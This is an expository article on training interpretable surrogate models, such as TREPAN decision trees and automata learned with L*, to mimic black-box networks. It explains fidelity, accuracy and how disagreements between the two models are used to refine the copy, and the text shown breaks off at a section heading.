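# Training interpretable models to mimic black-box networks, using their disagreements to improve the copy

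## What a surrogate is and how disagreement improves it

A surrogate model is a readable model, such as a small decision tree, that researchers train to reproduce the outputs of a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, usually a neural network or something comparably large. The larger model may predict well, but its internal numbers don't give a usable explanation of why it treats two cases differently. People can read the surrogate instead, but what they learn about the network holds only as far as the two models' outputs match. Mismatches are useful because each one marks an input on which the surrogate needs work. According to Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004), the field began at the end of the 1980s, when Gallant wrote a routine that extracted if-then rules from a simple neural network.

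In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, to identify patients at high risk of type II diabetes. They used the records of 578 patients of one healthcare provider, with 384 features per patient drawn from diagnosis codes, prescribed medications and demographics. A doctor who asks why the forest classed a patient as high risk will not learn much from the votes, so they trained a single tree of 31 nodes to imitate the forest. Reading their extracted trees revealed, among other things, a causal problem in the forest, which a physician confirmed.

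### Black boxes, readable models and distillation

The forest is a black-box model, meaning that anyone with access can obtain its outputs, but a person cannot follow how it produces them. A model can be a black box because it is too complex to follow or because it is kept secret. For example, a lender's secret credit-scoring formula may be short, but it is still a black box to the applicant.

An interpretable model is one whose whole computation a person can follow. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, with each result determining the next test, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. A rule list checks if-then rules in order and applies the first that fits. A sparse additive model adds up separate contributions from a few features. Size matters as much as type. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that a deep tree,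 or a linear model with hundreds of features, is no longer very interpretable, even though each part still has a plain meaning.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, instead of on the true labels. Most work on distillation has nothing to do with readability, because the student is just a smaller network that runs faster. The standard recipe, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, set it out, minimises a weighted sum

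$$\alpha\, L_{\text{true}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{teacher}},$$

where $L_{\text{true}}$ penalises departures from the true labels and $L_{\text{teacher}}$ penalises departures from the teacher's probabilities. With $\alpha = 0$ the true labels drop out and the student does nothing but imitate.

A surrogate, also called a mimic or a proxy, is an interpretable student model trained to imitate a black-box network. *ReasonX* (2026) gives the minimal recipe in a few lines of code. It trains a neural network on the data, collects the network's predicted labels for the same data, and fits a decision tree of depth three to those labels instead of the original ones. Other methods in this field build on this use of predicted labels.

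### The training objective

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general problem as

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g,h) + \lambda R(g).$$

The black-box model is $h$, the surrogate is $g$, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the family of readable models under consideration. The fidelity loss $L(g,h)$ measures how much the outputs of $g$ differ from those of $h$ on a chosen set of inputs, without using the true outcomes. The penalty $R(g)$ measures complexity, for instance as the number of leaves in a tree, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

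To see what $\lambda$ does, suppose a tree with 10 leaves disagrees with the network on 6% of inputs, and a tree with 40 leaves on 3%. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.002$ per leaf, the small tree's total is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08 and the large tree's is 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11, so the small tree is better because its total is lower. With $\lambda = 0.0005$, the totals are 0.065 and 0.05, and the large tree is better. The choice of $\lambda$ depends on how much more the user is willing to read for a closer match, which the data can't determine.

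There is also no agreed way to count complexity, as *Explaining Any ML Model?* (2022) observes. A tree can be measured by its longest path from root to leaf, but a linear model has no such path, so people count its non-zero coefficients instead. This makes surrogates of different types awkward to compare. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, avoid the complexity penalty by fixing the family of readable models in advance (trees of depth three, say) and minimising only the fidelity loss. The *ReasonX* recipe does the same.

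The inputs over which $L$ is computed also determine the kind of surrogate. A global surrogate imitates the black-box model over the whole range of inputs, usually represented by the training data or a sample that resembles it. A local surrogate imitates it only around a single case. LIME, the best-known local method, makes many altered copies of the case, obtains the black-box model's output for each, and fits a linear model with few features to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Imitating a small region is easier. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) notes that a linear model may closely match a complicated function in the right region even though it could not match it everywhere. However, the explanation holds only for that case and similar ones, so a different case needs a new explanation. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026)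 adds that local fits are most reliable where the black-box model is nearly linear and the altered copies still look like real data. TREPAN, VIPER and the other systems that feed disagreements back to the surrogate mostly try to imitate the whole model, or as much of it as a readable model can.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Two scores are easy to confuse. For a classifier and $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with true outcomes $y_i$,

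$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i)=h(x_i)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Fidelity compares the surrogate with the black-box model, and accuracy compares it with the world.

Take 1,000 cases with a yes-or-no answer. The network is right on 900 of them, and the surrogate gives the same answer as the network on 920. How accurate is the surrogate? The two models disagree on 80 cases, and since there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the models is right on each of those. Let $k$ be the number of these 80 cases on which the network is wrong. The surrogate loses $80-k$ of the network's 900 correct answers and gains $k$ correct answers that the network missed, which gives it

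$$900 - (80-k) + k = 820 + 2k$$

correct answers. The network makes 100 errors, enough to account for all 80 disagreements or for none of them, so $k$ can be anything from 0 to 80 and the surrogate's accuracy anything from 82% to 98%.

| Disagreements on which the network is wrong | Cases the surrogate gets right | Network errors that the surrogate repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 80 | 820 | 100 |
| 40 of 80 | 900 | 60 |
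| 80 of 80 | 980 | 20 |

All three surrogates have a fidelity of 92%. (With three or more possible answers both models can be wrong in different ways, so $k$ no longer fixes the accuracy, but the two extremes stay where they are.)

High accuracy also guarantees a minimum level of agreement. Stanton and colleagues give the example of two models trained independently, one 75% accurate and the other 95%, which must agree on at least 70% of cases because both are right so often. By the same reasoning, any model that is right on 900 of the 1,000 cases above agrees with the network on at least 800, even if it wasn't trained to imitate it, so 92% agreement is less impressive than it sounds.

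### Explaining the network or replacing it

Which score matters depends on what the surrogate is for. Zhou distinguished two purposes that researchers had conflated. Some want to understand a network that will stay in use, while others use the network only to produce an accurate model that people can read. At the time, researchers usually rated extracted rules on fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility together, as Andrews and colleagues had proposed in 1995. Zhou objected that fidelity and accuracy conflict wherever the network errs. The surrogate can't both match the network and be right on those inputs, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity has exactly the network's accuracy. He therefore proposed dropping accuracy as a criterion when the surrogate is meant to explain the network, and dropping fidelity when it is meant to replace the network.

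In the table, the surrogate with 980 correct answers is the best replacement of the three, but it has a serious fault as an explanation. It repeats only 20 of the network's 100 errors, so someone who reads it to find out where the network goes wrong will miss most of them. For this reason, Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, calls a surrogate that outperforms its black box "an actively bad result" when the aim is understanding. The surrogate with 820 correct answers would be a poor replacement, but it repeats all 100 of the network's errors, mixed with 80 of its own.

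A surrogate's accuracy does not measure how well it explains the original model. The diabetes forest, for example, reached an F1 score of only 0.24 on held-out patients. F1 combines the share of flagged patients who have the condition with the share of actual cases that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1. A tree that copied the forest exactly would predict just as badly, but it would still correctly explain what the forest was doing.

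High fidelity can also mislead someone who wants to replace the original model with the copy. Bewley cites an experiment with decision trees that imitated driving programs. The largest trees matched the original on more than 99.9% of unseen test inputs, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

I would soften Zhou's rule in one respect, on the evidence of the distillation experiments.

 

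Stanton and colleagues distilled image classifiers and found that students that more closely matched a teacher made of three networks were also slightly more accurate. When teacher and student were single networks of the same design, closer matching made the student less accurate. Someone building a replacement can therefore sensibly train for fidelity if the teacher is clearly the better model, but they still need true outcomes to show that the replacement works.

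### The loop

Systems that learn from disagreement differ a good deal in detail, but most follow the same cycle:

1. Fit a surrogate to the black-box model's outputs on a starting set of inputs.
2. Search for disagreements, that is, inputs on which the two models give different outputs.
3. Obtain the black-box model's outputs on those inputs and, often, on others in the same region.
4. Revise the surrogate in the light of the new outputs.
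5. Repeat until the search finds too few disagreements to matter, or until the surrogate reaches its size limit or the queries run out.

A query is one request for the black-box model's output on a chosen input. A counterexample is a disagreement that the learning algorithm uses to revise the surrogate.

The cycle is practical because the black-box model can produce a prediction for any input immediately. Someone training a surrogate for a diabetes model can invent a patient and get the forest's prediction, without waiting to see whether a real patient falls ill. But invented patients may not resemble real ones. Bastani and colleagues address this by first fitting a probability distribution to the real records. Before adding each branch to their tree, they sample new inputs from the part of that distribution that reaches the branch and run the black-box model on each. On a prostate-cancer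 dataset of only 97 patients, their trees reached an F1 score of 0.900 measured against a forest's predictions, compared with 0.818 for CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.

A surrogate can be revised even when it hasn't given a wrong answer. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) uses a surrogate made of boxes in the input space, each with its own prediction, and updates it when an observation falls outside every box.

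A search that finds no disagreements does not prove that the models are identical. According to Vidal and Ferry, Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that deciding whether a decision tree computes the same function as a given ensemble of trees is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. That result concerns an ensemble whose internal structure can be inspected. If a model can only be queried and its inputs are continuous, the two models could still disagree on an untested input, however many tested inputs they agree on.

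### Why the two models disagree

Three things can cause a disagreement, and more queries reliably cure only one of them.

A surrogate may disagree with the network in a region where it had no training data. Two trees can match the network on every input tried so far and still differ elsewhere, so the data can't show which one is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a question of identifiability, meaning whether the chosen queries can distinguish the candidate surrogates. The remedy is to query the network in the neglected region. In an easy test by Stanton and colleagues, the teacher was a small network trained on 200 images of handwritten digits, and the student had the same design. After training on enough further images labelled with the teacher's outputs, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images.

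The surrogate may be too simple to express the network's function. Suppose the network outputs yes whenever two measurements, each between 0 and 1, add up to more than 1. The boundary between yes and no is then a diagonal line across the square of possible inputs, and a tree that tests one measurement at a time can only approximate it with a staircase. A tree that cuts the square into four equal vertical strips, then cuts each strip once at the best height, has eight leaves and disagrees with the network on 6.25% of the square. More queries will place the steps correctly, but they will not reduce the disagreement below 6.25%. Eight strips and sixteen leaves would halve it.

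The learning algorithm may also fail to find a good fit. In a harder test, Stanton and colleagues used a larger network and photographs in 100 classes. The student again had the teacher's exact design, so it had the capacity to match the teacher perfectly, but agreement stayed far below 99%. Extra images helped only modestly. They identify difficult optimisation as a key reason, because the training procedure did not find a student that matched the teacher even on the training images.

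Trees fail differently because most tree-learning algorithms are greedy, meaning they choose the question that looks best at each step and never revisit it. Suppose the network outputs "yes" when exactly one of two independent conditions holds, each true half the time. A tree with four leaves can express this rule perfectly, but no first question improves the prediction on its own, so a greedy algorithm that stops when there is no gain will stop before making any split.

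Bastani and colleagues proved that as the number of samples per branch grows, their extracted tree converges to the tree that the same greedy procedure would build, at the same size, with unlimited data. The proof assumes, among other things, that there are no exact ties between possible questions. The tree does not converge to the black-box model, because more queries remove only the sampling error and leave any error from the size limit and the greedy procedure.

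A quick first check for the cause of a disagreement is whether it occurs on inputs from the surrogate's training set. If it does, missing data cannot be the whole explanation. If a larger surrogate removes the disagreement, the old one was probably too simple. If a better training algorithm removes it at the same size, the old algorithm was at fault.

### What to do with a disagreement

How to correct a disagreement depends on its cause. If the surrogate is too simple where it fails, it should be enlarged there. TREPAN, a 1995 algorithm that turns a trained network into a decision tree, grows its tree this way. A surrogate that has missed a distinction or drawn it wrongly needs its structure corrected. For example, methods that extract an automaton (a diagram of states and transitions) from a network that reads sequences use a counterexample to separate inputs that the automaton had wrongly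 grouped together.

Adding or reweighting training data helps when the data has gaps or when some mistakes matter more than others. VIPER does this for programs that control a moving system, and Trustee adds data in rounds for network traffic classifiers. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone* (2026), a language model builds the surrogate, so the response to a disagreement isn't fixed in advance by an algorithm.

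The remaining option is to leave the input to the network, as Route, Interpret, Repeat does with the cases that its interpretable models handle worst. Vidal and Ferry describe the general form of such hybrids, in which an interpretable model answers inside a region $\Omega$ of the input space and the black-box model answers everywhere else. Coverage is the share of inputs inside $\Omega$. If the interpretable model handles 600 of 1,000 cases, coverage is 60%, and the other 400 decisions are as opaque as before.

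## TREPAN: growing a decision tree where it matches the network worst

An ordinary tree-learning algorithm has a fixed set of examples, and each test in the tree divides them further. If the tests split a set of 303 heart patients evenly, only about 19 patients remain at each node after four tests, which leaves little data for choosing the fifth. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, pointed out that a tree that imitates a network can avoid this shortage, because the network can label any number of new inputs. According to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), their algorithm, TREPAN, was the first to extract a decision tree from a trained network. It uses only the network's answers, so it can also be applied to other opaque models. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), gives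 "trees parroting networks" as one meaning of the name.

### How the tree grows

TREPAN first labels the network's training inputs with the network's own answers. The tree starts as a single leaf that gives the most common answer. TREPAN then repeatedly picks a leaf and replaces it with a test that has two new leaves below it.

Choosing a good test requires many labelled inputs. In the 1995 experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 to choose each test, adding artificial inputs when too few training inputs reached the leaf. An artificial input must satisfy every condition on the path from the root to the leaf, so TREPAN models how each feature varies in the training data, excludes the values that the path forbids, and draws a value for each feature separately. It models a feature with a few possible values by the frequency of each value, and a continuous feature by a kernel density estimate,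 which places a small bell curve on every observed value and adds the curves together.

Craven's thesis gives an example with two features. The first, $x_1$, is uniform between 0 and 1, and the second, $x_2$, is true half the time. The path requires $x_1 > 0.4$ and at least one of two other conditions, $x_1 < 0.6$ or $x_2$ true. Given $x_1 > 0.4$, these have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. TREPAN picks one of them to enforce, with probabilities in the same ratio (2/5 and 3/5), and then draws the values. This skews the sample slightly, because both conditions hold in $\frac{2}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{3} = 40\%$ of the draws but would hold in only 25% of the inputs reaching the leaf if the features followed their original distributions.

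The second requirement in that example is a 1-of-2 test. TREPAN's tests generally have the form m-of-n, where the test lists $n$ conditions and an input passes if at least $m$ hold. One of Craven's trees for heart disease opens with a 4-of-10 test, whose conditions include female sex, no angina during exercise and a normal resting electrocardiogram. To build a test like this, TREPAN finds the best single condition and then tries adding others, either leaving $m$ unchanged or raising it by one. It keeps the additions that better separate the network's answers.

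These tests keep trees small, but a small tree isn't always easy to understand. Craven's example tree for recognising protein-coding DNA has two tests, one of which requires 14 of 28 conditions to hold. There are 40,116,600 ways to choose those 14. A reader can apply the test by counting, but would struggle to say what it means.

A leaf becomes final once the sample shows, with 95% confidence, that the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the inputs that reach it. The tree also stops growing when it reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

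### Which leaf to expand first

TREPAN always expands the leaf $n$ with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

where $\text{reach}(n)$ is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf and $\text{fidelity}(n)$ is the estimated share of those on which the tree and the network agree. The product is the share of all inputs that arrive at this leaf and get a different answer from the network. Added up over every leaf, these products give the tree's total rate of disagreement, so TREPAN works on whichever leaf contributes most to it.

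Suppose 30% of inputs reach leaf A, where fidelity is 0.90, and 5% reach leaf B, where it is 0.50. A's score is 0.30 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.030, and B's is 0.05 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.025. TREPAN therefore expands A first, even though the tree matches the network less often at B. If the new test at A produces one leaf with 20% of inputs and a fidelity of 0.97, and another with 10% of inputs and a fidelity of 0.84, their scores are 0.006 and 0.016. TREPAN then expands B, unless the tree has reached its size limit.

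B can't score higher than this because, with two possible answers, a leaf that gives the more common one matches the network at least half the time. A leaf that 5% of inputs reach therefore has a maximum score of 0.025. A leaf that 30% of inputs reach will always come before the 5% leaf if the larger leaf's fidelity is below about 0.917. This order suits someone who wants the highest overall agreement from a small tree, but not an auditor concerned with the 5%. Printing each leaf's fidelity next to its answer helps. *ReasonX* similarly attaches to each leaf of a surrogate tree the estimated probability that the black-box model gives the same output.

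The score also measures how much disagreement a leaf contains, which can differ from how much a new test would remove. For example, one more test may barely reduce the disagreement where the network's boundary runs diagonally across the features.

In practice, the order of expansion made little difference to fidelity. Craven compared TREPAN on six datasets with a version that grew the tree one level at a time, and the two had nearly the same fidelity at equal sizes. Expanding the worst leaf first mainly gave finer control over the size of the tree. The m-of-n tests mattered more. On one dataset, TREPAN trees with a single test matched the network better than much larger trees that tested one feature at a time.

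### The 1995 results

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks. Two involved DNA: recognising protein-coding regions (20,000 examples, 64 features) and recognising promoters, the stretches where the copying of a gene begins (468 examples, 57 features). The other two were diagnosing heart disease (303 patients, 13 features) and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes (435 members, 15 features). They made the voting task harder by removing the vote that looked most informative, on a freeze in physicians' fees. For comparison, they trained trees directly on the true labels with C4.5, a standard algorithm. All scores come from held-out real examples.

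| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree | Conditions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.8 |

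The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. Training a tree on a network's predictions can therefore work better than training it on the original labels, at least where the network is clearly the better model. The TREPAN trees were much smaller than the C4.5 trees only on protein coding. A C4.5 test contains one condition, while a TREPAN test can contain several, so on the other three tasks the TREPAN trees had fewer tests but slightly more conditions, or about twice as many for promoters.

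Craven and Shavlik didn't report how often the C4.5 trees agreed with the networks, so the fidelity scores lack a baseline. A rough substitute is the agreement expected between two models that are as accurate as TREPAN's tree and the network but make unrelated errors. That would be about 72% for heart disease, far below TREPAN's 94.1%, and about 81% for promoters, not much below its 85.7%.

The promoter tree is also a poor guide to the network's mistakes. Each task has only two answers, so exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree, and the table gives enough information to calculate how many of the network's errors each tree repeats. On promoters, the models disagree on 14.3% of examples and the tree is 3 points less accurate, so only the network is right on 8.65% of examples and only the tree is right on 5.65%. Since the network errs on 9.4% of examples, the tree repeats only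 about 40% of its errors. The same calculation gives about 58% for protein coding, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease.

In his thesis, Craven allowed up to 31 tests and considered at least 10,000 inputs at each node. Fidelity on promoters rose to 89.1%, but the trees contained 105.5 conditions on average. He attributed the difficulty to the networks giving significant weight to so many of the 57 features that only a fairly large tree could represent the networks.

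### Model extraction: sampling densely at every node

*Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes an algorithm that also labels artificial inputs with the black-box model but doesn't use disagreements to decide where the tree should grow. The algorithm draws a new sample at every leaf and finds the test that best separates the model's answers there. A longer account, *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics* (Bastani, Bastani and Kim), specifies that the algorithm next splits the leaf with the largest gain. Gain is the reduction in Gini impurity, which is $1 - \sum_y p_y^2$, where $p_y$ is the share of inputs with answer $y$.

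This can reverse TREPAN's order. With two possible answers, leaf A above has an impurity of $1 - 0.9^2 - 0.1^2 = 0.18$ and leaf B has an impurity of 0.50. If a perfect test exists for each leaf, B has the larger gain and is split first, because the gain does not depend on how many inputs reach the leaf. Small groups can therefore be split early, but the algorithm may use a test on a group too rare to matter.

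The artificial inputs come from a mixture of Gaussians, a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters that the algorithm fits to the training data. Within a cluster the features vary independently, but clusters with different centres can represent features that tend to go together. The path to a leaf restricts each feature to an interval, so the sampler gives cluster $j$ a new weight proportional to

$$w_j \prod_i q_{ji}.$$

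Here $w_j$ is the cluster's original weight, and $q_{ji}$ is the probability that a value drawn from the cluster's bell curve for feature $i$ falls inside that feature's interval. The sampler picks a cluster using the adjusted weights and draws each feature from that cluster's bell curve, cut off at the ends of the interval.

For example, if two equally weighted clusters of patients are centred on ages 30 and 65, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, the older cluster's weight rises from 50% to about 98% on a path that requires an age over 50. The sampler will then draw cholesterol values almost entirely from the older cluster's range. The 1995 version of TREPAN would draw them from the range for all patients, because it models each feature separately.

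Stated exactly, the convergence result concerns the extracted tree $T$ and the greedy tree $T^*$ that unlimited data would give. For any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, some number of samples ensures with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{P}}[T(x) \neq T^*(x)] \le \epsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the fitted mixture. The 2017 paper prints "=" where the sense requires "≠", which would guarantee that the two trees almost always disagree. The longer account states the result correctly. Neither version of this theorem gives the number of samples needed. For features that are all yes-or-no, the longer account does bound the number needed to reproduce the model exactly with a full-depth tree, but the bound grows with $2^{d+3}$ for $d$ features. With the 64 features of the protein-coding data, that factor alone is about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$.

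The 2017 experiments compared these trees with CART, which learned from the black-box model's predictions on the training inputs alone. Both were limited to 31 nodes. For a random forest trained on breast-cancer data, the extracted tree's F1 score against the forest's predictions was 0.957, compared with 0.945 for CART. For a neural network that identified the origin of wines, the scores were 0.913 and 0.905, and for a random forest on the same wines, 0.938 and 0.890. The extracted tree also beat CART at copying a pole-balancing controller and a random forest trained on student grades. But most of the F1 margins are small, and the paper reports no uncertainty for them. The wine dataset has only 178 examples, so one or two wines could account for a gap of 0.008.

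### What people found by reading the trees

Bastani and colleagues also tested whether the extracted trees would reveal a known fault in a model. The breast-cancer data records whether the cancer returned within 24 months and how long it took to return. They trained a random forest to predict the first and deliberately left the second among its inputs, even though it reveals the answer. They repeated this on ten random splits of the data and extracted a seven-node tree each time. The invalid feature appeared in all ten trees and was the first test in six. This is an easy case, because a feature that reveals the answer should dominate both the forest and any reasonable copy.

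In a second experiment, forests predicted students' grades on a 20-point scale, and gender appeared in seven of the ten small trees extracted from them. The forest's average predictions for male and female students differed by a mean of 0.49 points in those seven cases and 0.25 points in the three where the tree left gender out. A feature's absence from the tree is therefore weak evidence that the model's predictions don't vary with it.

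Three physicians spotted the causal problem in the diabetes forest when they read a tree extracted from it. The tree classed patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had an additional complaint, such as abdominal pain or a fungal nail infection. The physicians suspected that these patients saw a doctor more often and had therefore received preventive care. Testing this required separate data, so Bastani and colleagues checked the records of other healthcare providers. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, diabetes was more common in those with no visits in the past year than in those with one. A provider that used the forest to allocate preventive care might have withdrawn it from patients whose risk was low because they were receiving it.

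Craven and Shavlik estimated readability by counting tests and conditions. Bastani and colleagues tested it by asking 46 graduate students questions about the diabetes tree and about a rule list trained on the same forest's answers. The students answered more accurately with the tree, although it was much larger. On one pair of similar questions, 91% were right with the tree and 65% with the rule list. Many students using the rule list kept applying later rules after an earlier one had already determined the answer. The study covers one dataset and readers with some training in machine learning or data science, so physicians might do better or worse.

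### Do the artificial inputs resemble real ones?

Both methods depend on artificial inputs that resemble the ones the black-box model will receive in use. Craven tested the value of TREPAN's artificial inputs by leaving them out and measuring fidelity on real held-out examples. Fidelity was clearly worse for heart disease, promoters and predicting the stresses in English words. It hardly changed for voting or for protein coding, where the 20,000 real examples were probably already enough. But on a sixth task, diagnosing faults in local telephone lines, leaving out the artificial inputs raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%.

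Craven's explanation was that the telephone features depend on one another in ways that TREPAN's sampling ignores. As an extreme example, suppose ten yes-or-no features always have the same value, and each is "yes" half the time. Real inputs then show only two patterns, all "yes" or all "no". Drawing each feature separately produces 1,024 equally likely patterns, so only 0.2% of the artificial inputs could occur in real data. The network will classify the other 99.8% too, but its training data did not constrain those classifications, and a tree with a size limit will waste tests on reproducing them.

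Even a crude model of the data helped. When Craven instead drew artificial inputs uniformly from all possible values, fidelity was considerably worse on three of the six tasks, most of all on telephone faults. He also tried to capture some of the dependencies between features by re-estimating the feature distributions at individual nodes, but this made almost no difference on any task.

A Gaussian mixture can represent dependencies between features if there is enough data to fit enough clusters. The diabetes study had 382 features and about 400 training patients. Each cluster needs a mean and a variance for every feature, which makes 764 numbers per cluster, and each added cluster leaves fewer patients for estimating them. The sampling formula also draws real numbers for every feature, even for diagnoses that a patient either has or doesn't have.

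The convergence theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it is about agreement over the fitted mixture. If the mixture is wrong, more sampling brings the tree closer to the best greedy tree for the wrong distribution. Craven's practical check is to train one tree with artificial inputs and one without, then compare how well they match the network on real inputs that neither has seen. This needs no true outcomes, since the network supplies the labels. For the same reason, Craven suggested querying the network on real unlabelled examples where they are plentiful, such as DNA sequences whose function is not yet known.

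An organisation may share its model but not its data, leaving no real inputs to learn from. *TabKD* (2026) addresses this case for models that work on tables of features. It uses artificial queries designed to cover all pairwise combinations of feature ranges, on the hypothesis that a student learns more from interactions between features than from features taken one at a time. The queries show how the network responds to each pair, but not which pairs are common in real data.

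### Extracting trees from networks in 2025 and 2026

Craven acknowledged that TREPAN had no strong guarantee of how much computation it would need to reach a given fidelity. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) addresses this with TREPAC, a similar algorithm that uses "probably approximately correct" learning theory to estimate how much data and how many tests a tree needs. The early methods also grow their trees greedily. Vidal and Ferry note that solvers that search for the best possible tree of a given size could use a black-box model's answers as labels instead of the true ones.

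Neither change helps when a readable tree is too simple to match the network. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured how well ordinary trees imitate networks around a single case. The trees' fidelity levelled off or fell once the network had two or three layers, because trees that test one feature at a time fit curved boundaries badly.

Much larger trees help on some tasks. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) turned networks that control simulated systems into trees with a maximum size of 1,024. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, the tree's average reward was 488 and the network's was 500. On one version of a lunar-landing task, the tree scored higher than the network, 233 to 149. But on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where a simulated body has to run or walk, the tree kept only 56% and 46% of the network's reward.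 Trees near the maximum size would also be hard to read, since people in the studies by Bastani and colleagues had difficulty with more than 32 leaves.

Some recent work on trees is mainly about speed. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a large model for tabular data and a tool that distils it into an ensemble of trees with similar performance and very fast predictions. The developers mention users who face interpretability or regulatory requirements, but an ensemble of trees is the kind of black box that Bastani and colleagues set out to explain. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) similarly distils such models into ensembles that run on ordinary processors.

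Other researchers get compact rules by looking inside the network, which requires more access than TREPAN does. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) gives a small example in which the network outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. A greedy tree built from only the inputs has no useful first test. The tree-learning algorithm C5.0 needs only one test on one unit when it is given the values of the network's internal units, because the network has already combined the inputs. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts rules from language models fine-tuned to classify text, using variables read from their internal layers. With 16 variables, the rules matched the classifier on at least 90% of held-out texts in three of six tasks. For film reviews, the rules needed 32 variables to reach 90.2%.

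## Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network by counterexamples

Decision trees suit inputs with a fixed list of features, such as a patient's record. But an email address or a line of code can have any length, and the order of its symbols matters. The finite automaton is a common readable model for such sequences. It has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. The automaton begins in its start state, reads a string one symbol at a time, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. The strings it accepts make up its language. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

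One example language is the set of strings of a's and b's in which the number of a's is divisible by three, including strings with no a's. An automaton for this language needs three states, one for each possible remainder. Reading an a moves it to the next remainder, reading a b leaves its state unchanged, and only remainder 0 is accepting.

*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) showed how to learn any regular language exactly from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) notes that finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed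 set of labelled strings is NP-hard in general, while Angluin's algorithm, L*, which chooses its own queries, takes time polynomial in the number of states.

### How L* works

L* keeps a table. Each row stands for a string, each column for a suffix to put after it, and each entry records whether the combined string belongs to the language. If two strings have different rows, adding some suffix to both puts only one of them in the language, so they must lead to different states. L* treats strings with identical rows as leading to the same state until it finds evidence that they don't.

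For the divisible-by-three language, the table starts with one row and one column, both for the empty string, which belongs to the language. L* then checks each one-letter extension. The string "b" also belongs, so its row matches the first. The string "a" doesn't belong, so its row matches no existing state and the table is not closed, meaning the automaton would have no state to move to after reading an a. L* makes "a" a second state and checks "aa" and "ab". Neither belongs to the language, so both match "a", and the table is closed. It describes a two-state automaton that accepts only strings without an a, since it moves to a rejecting state at the first a and stays there.

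An equivalence query now returns the counterexample "aaa", and L* adds rows for "aa" and "aaa". The rows for "a" and "aa" are identical, since neither string belongs to the language, so the two strings should lead to the same state. But adding an "a" to each gives "aa", which doesn't belong, and "aaa", which does, so the table is inconsistent. *Learning Automata* (2024) describes fixing this by adding a column for the letter that exposed the difference followed by the suffix on which the difference appeared. Here that suffix is empty, so the new column is "a".

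| String | In the language? | In the language after adding "a"? | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | 0 |
| a | no | no | 1 |
| aa | no | yes | 2 |
| aaa | yes | no | 0 |

The three different rows give the three states, and the second equivalence query confirms the automaton. The whole run uses membership queries on 14 different strings.

The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove bounds for a later version of the algorithm. If the smallest correct automaton has $m$ states and the alphabet has $k$ symbols, the learner needs at most $m$ equivalence queries and $m^2(1+k)$ membership queries to fill the table, plus about $\log_2 n$ more for each counterexample of length $n$. With ten states and three symbols, the learner needs at most 10 equivalence queries and 400 membership queries for the table.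 The first bound holds because each counterexample adds at least one state, and the learner can never create more than $m$ states.

### Searching a network for a counterexample

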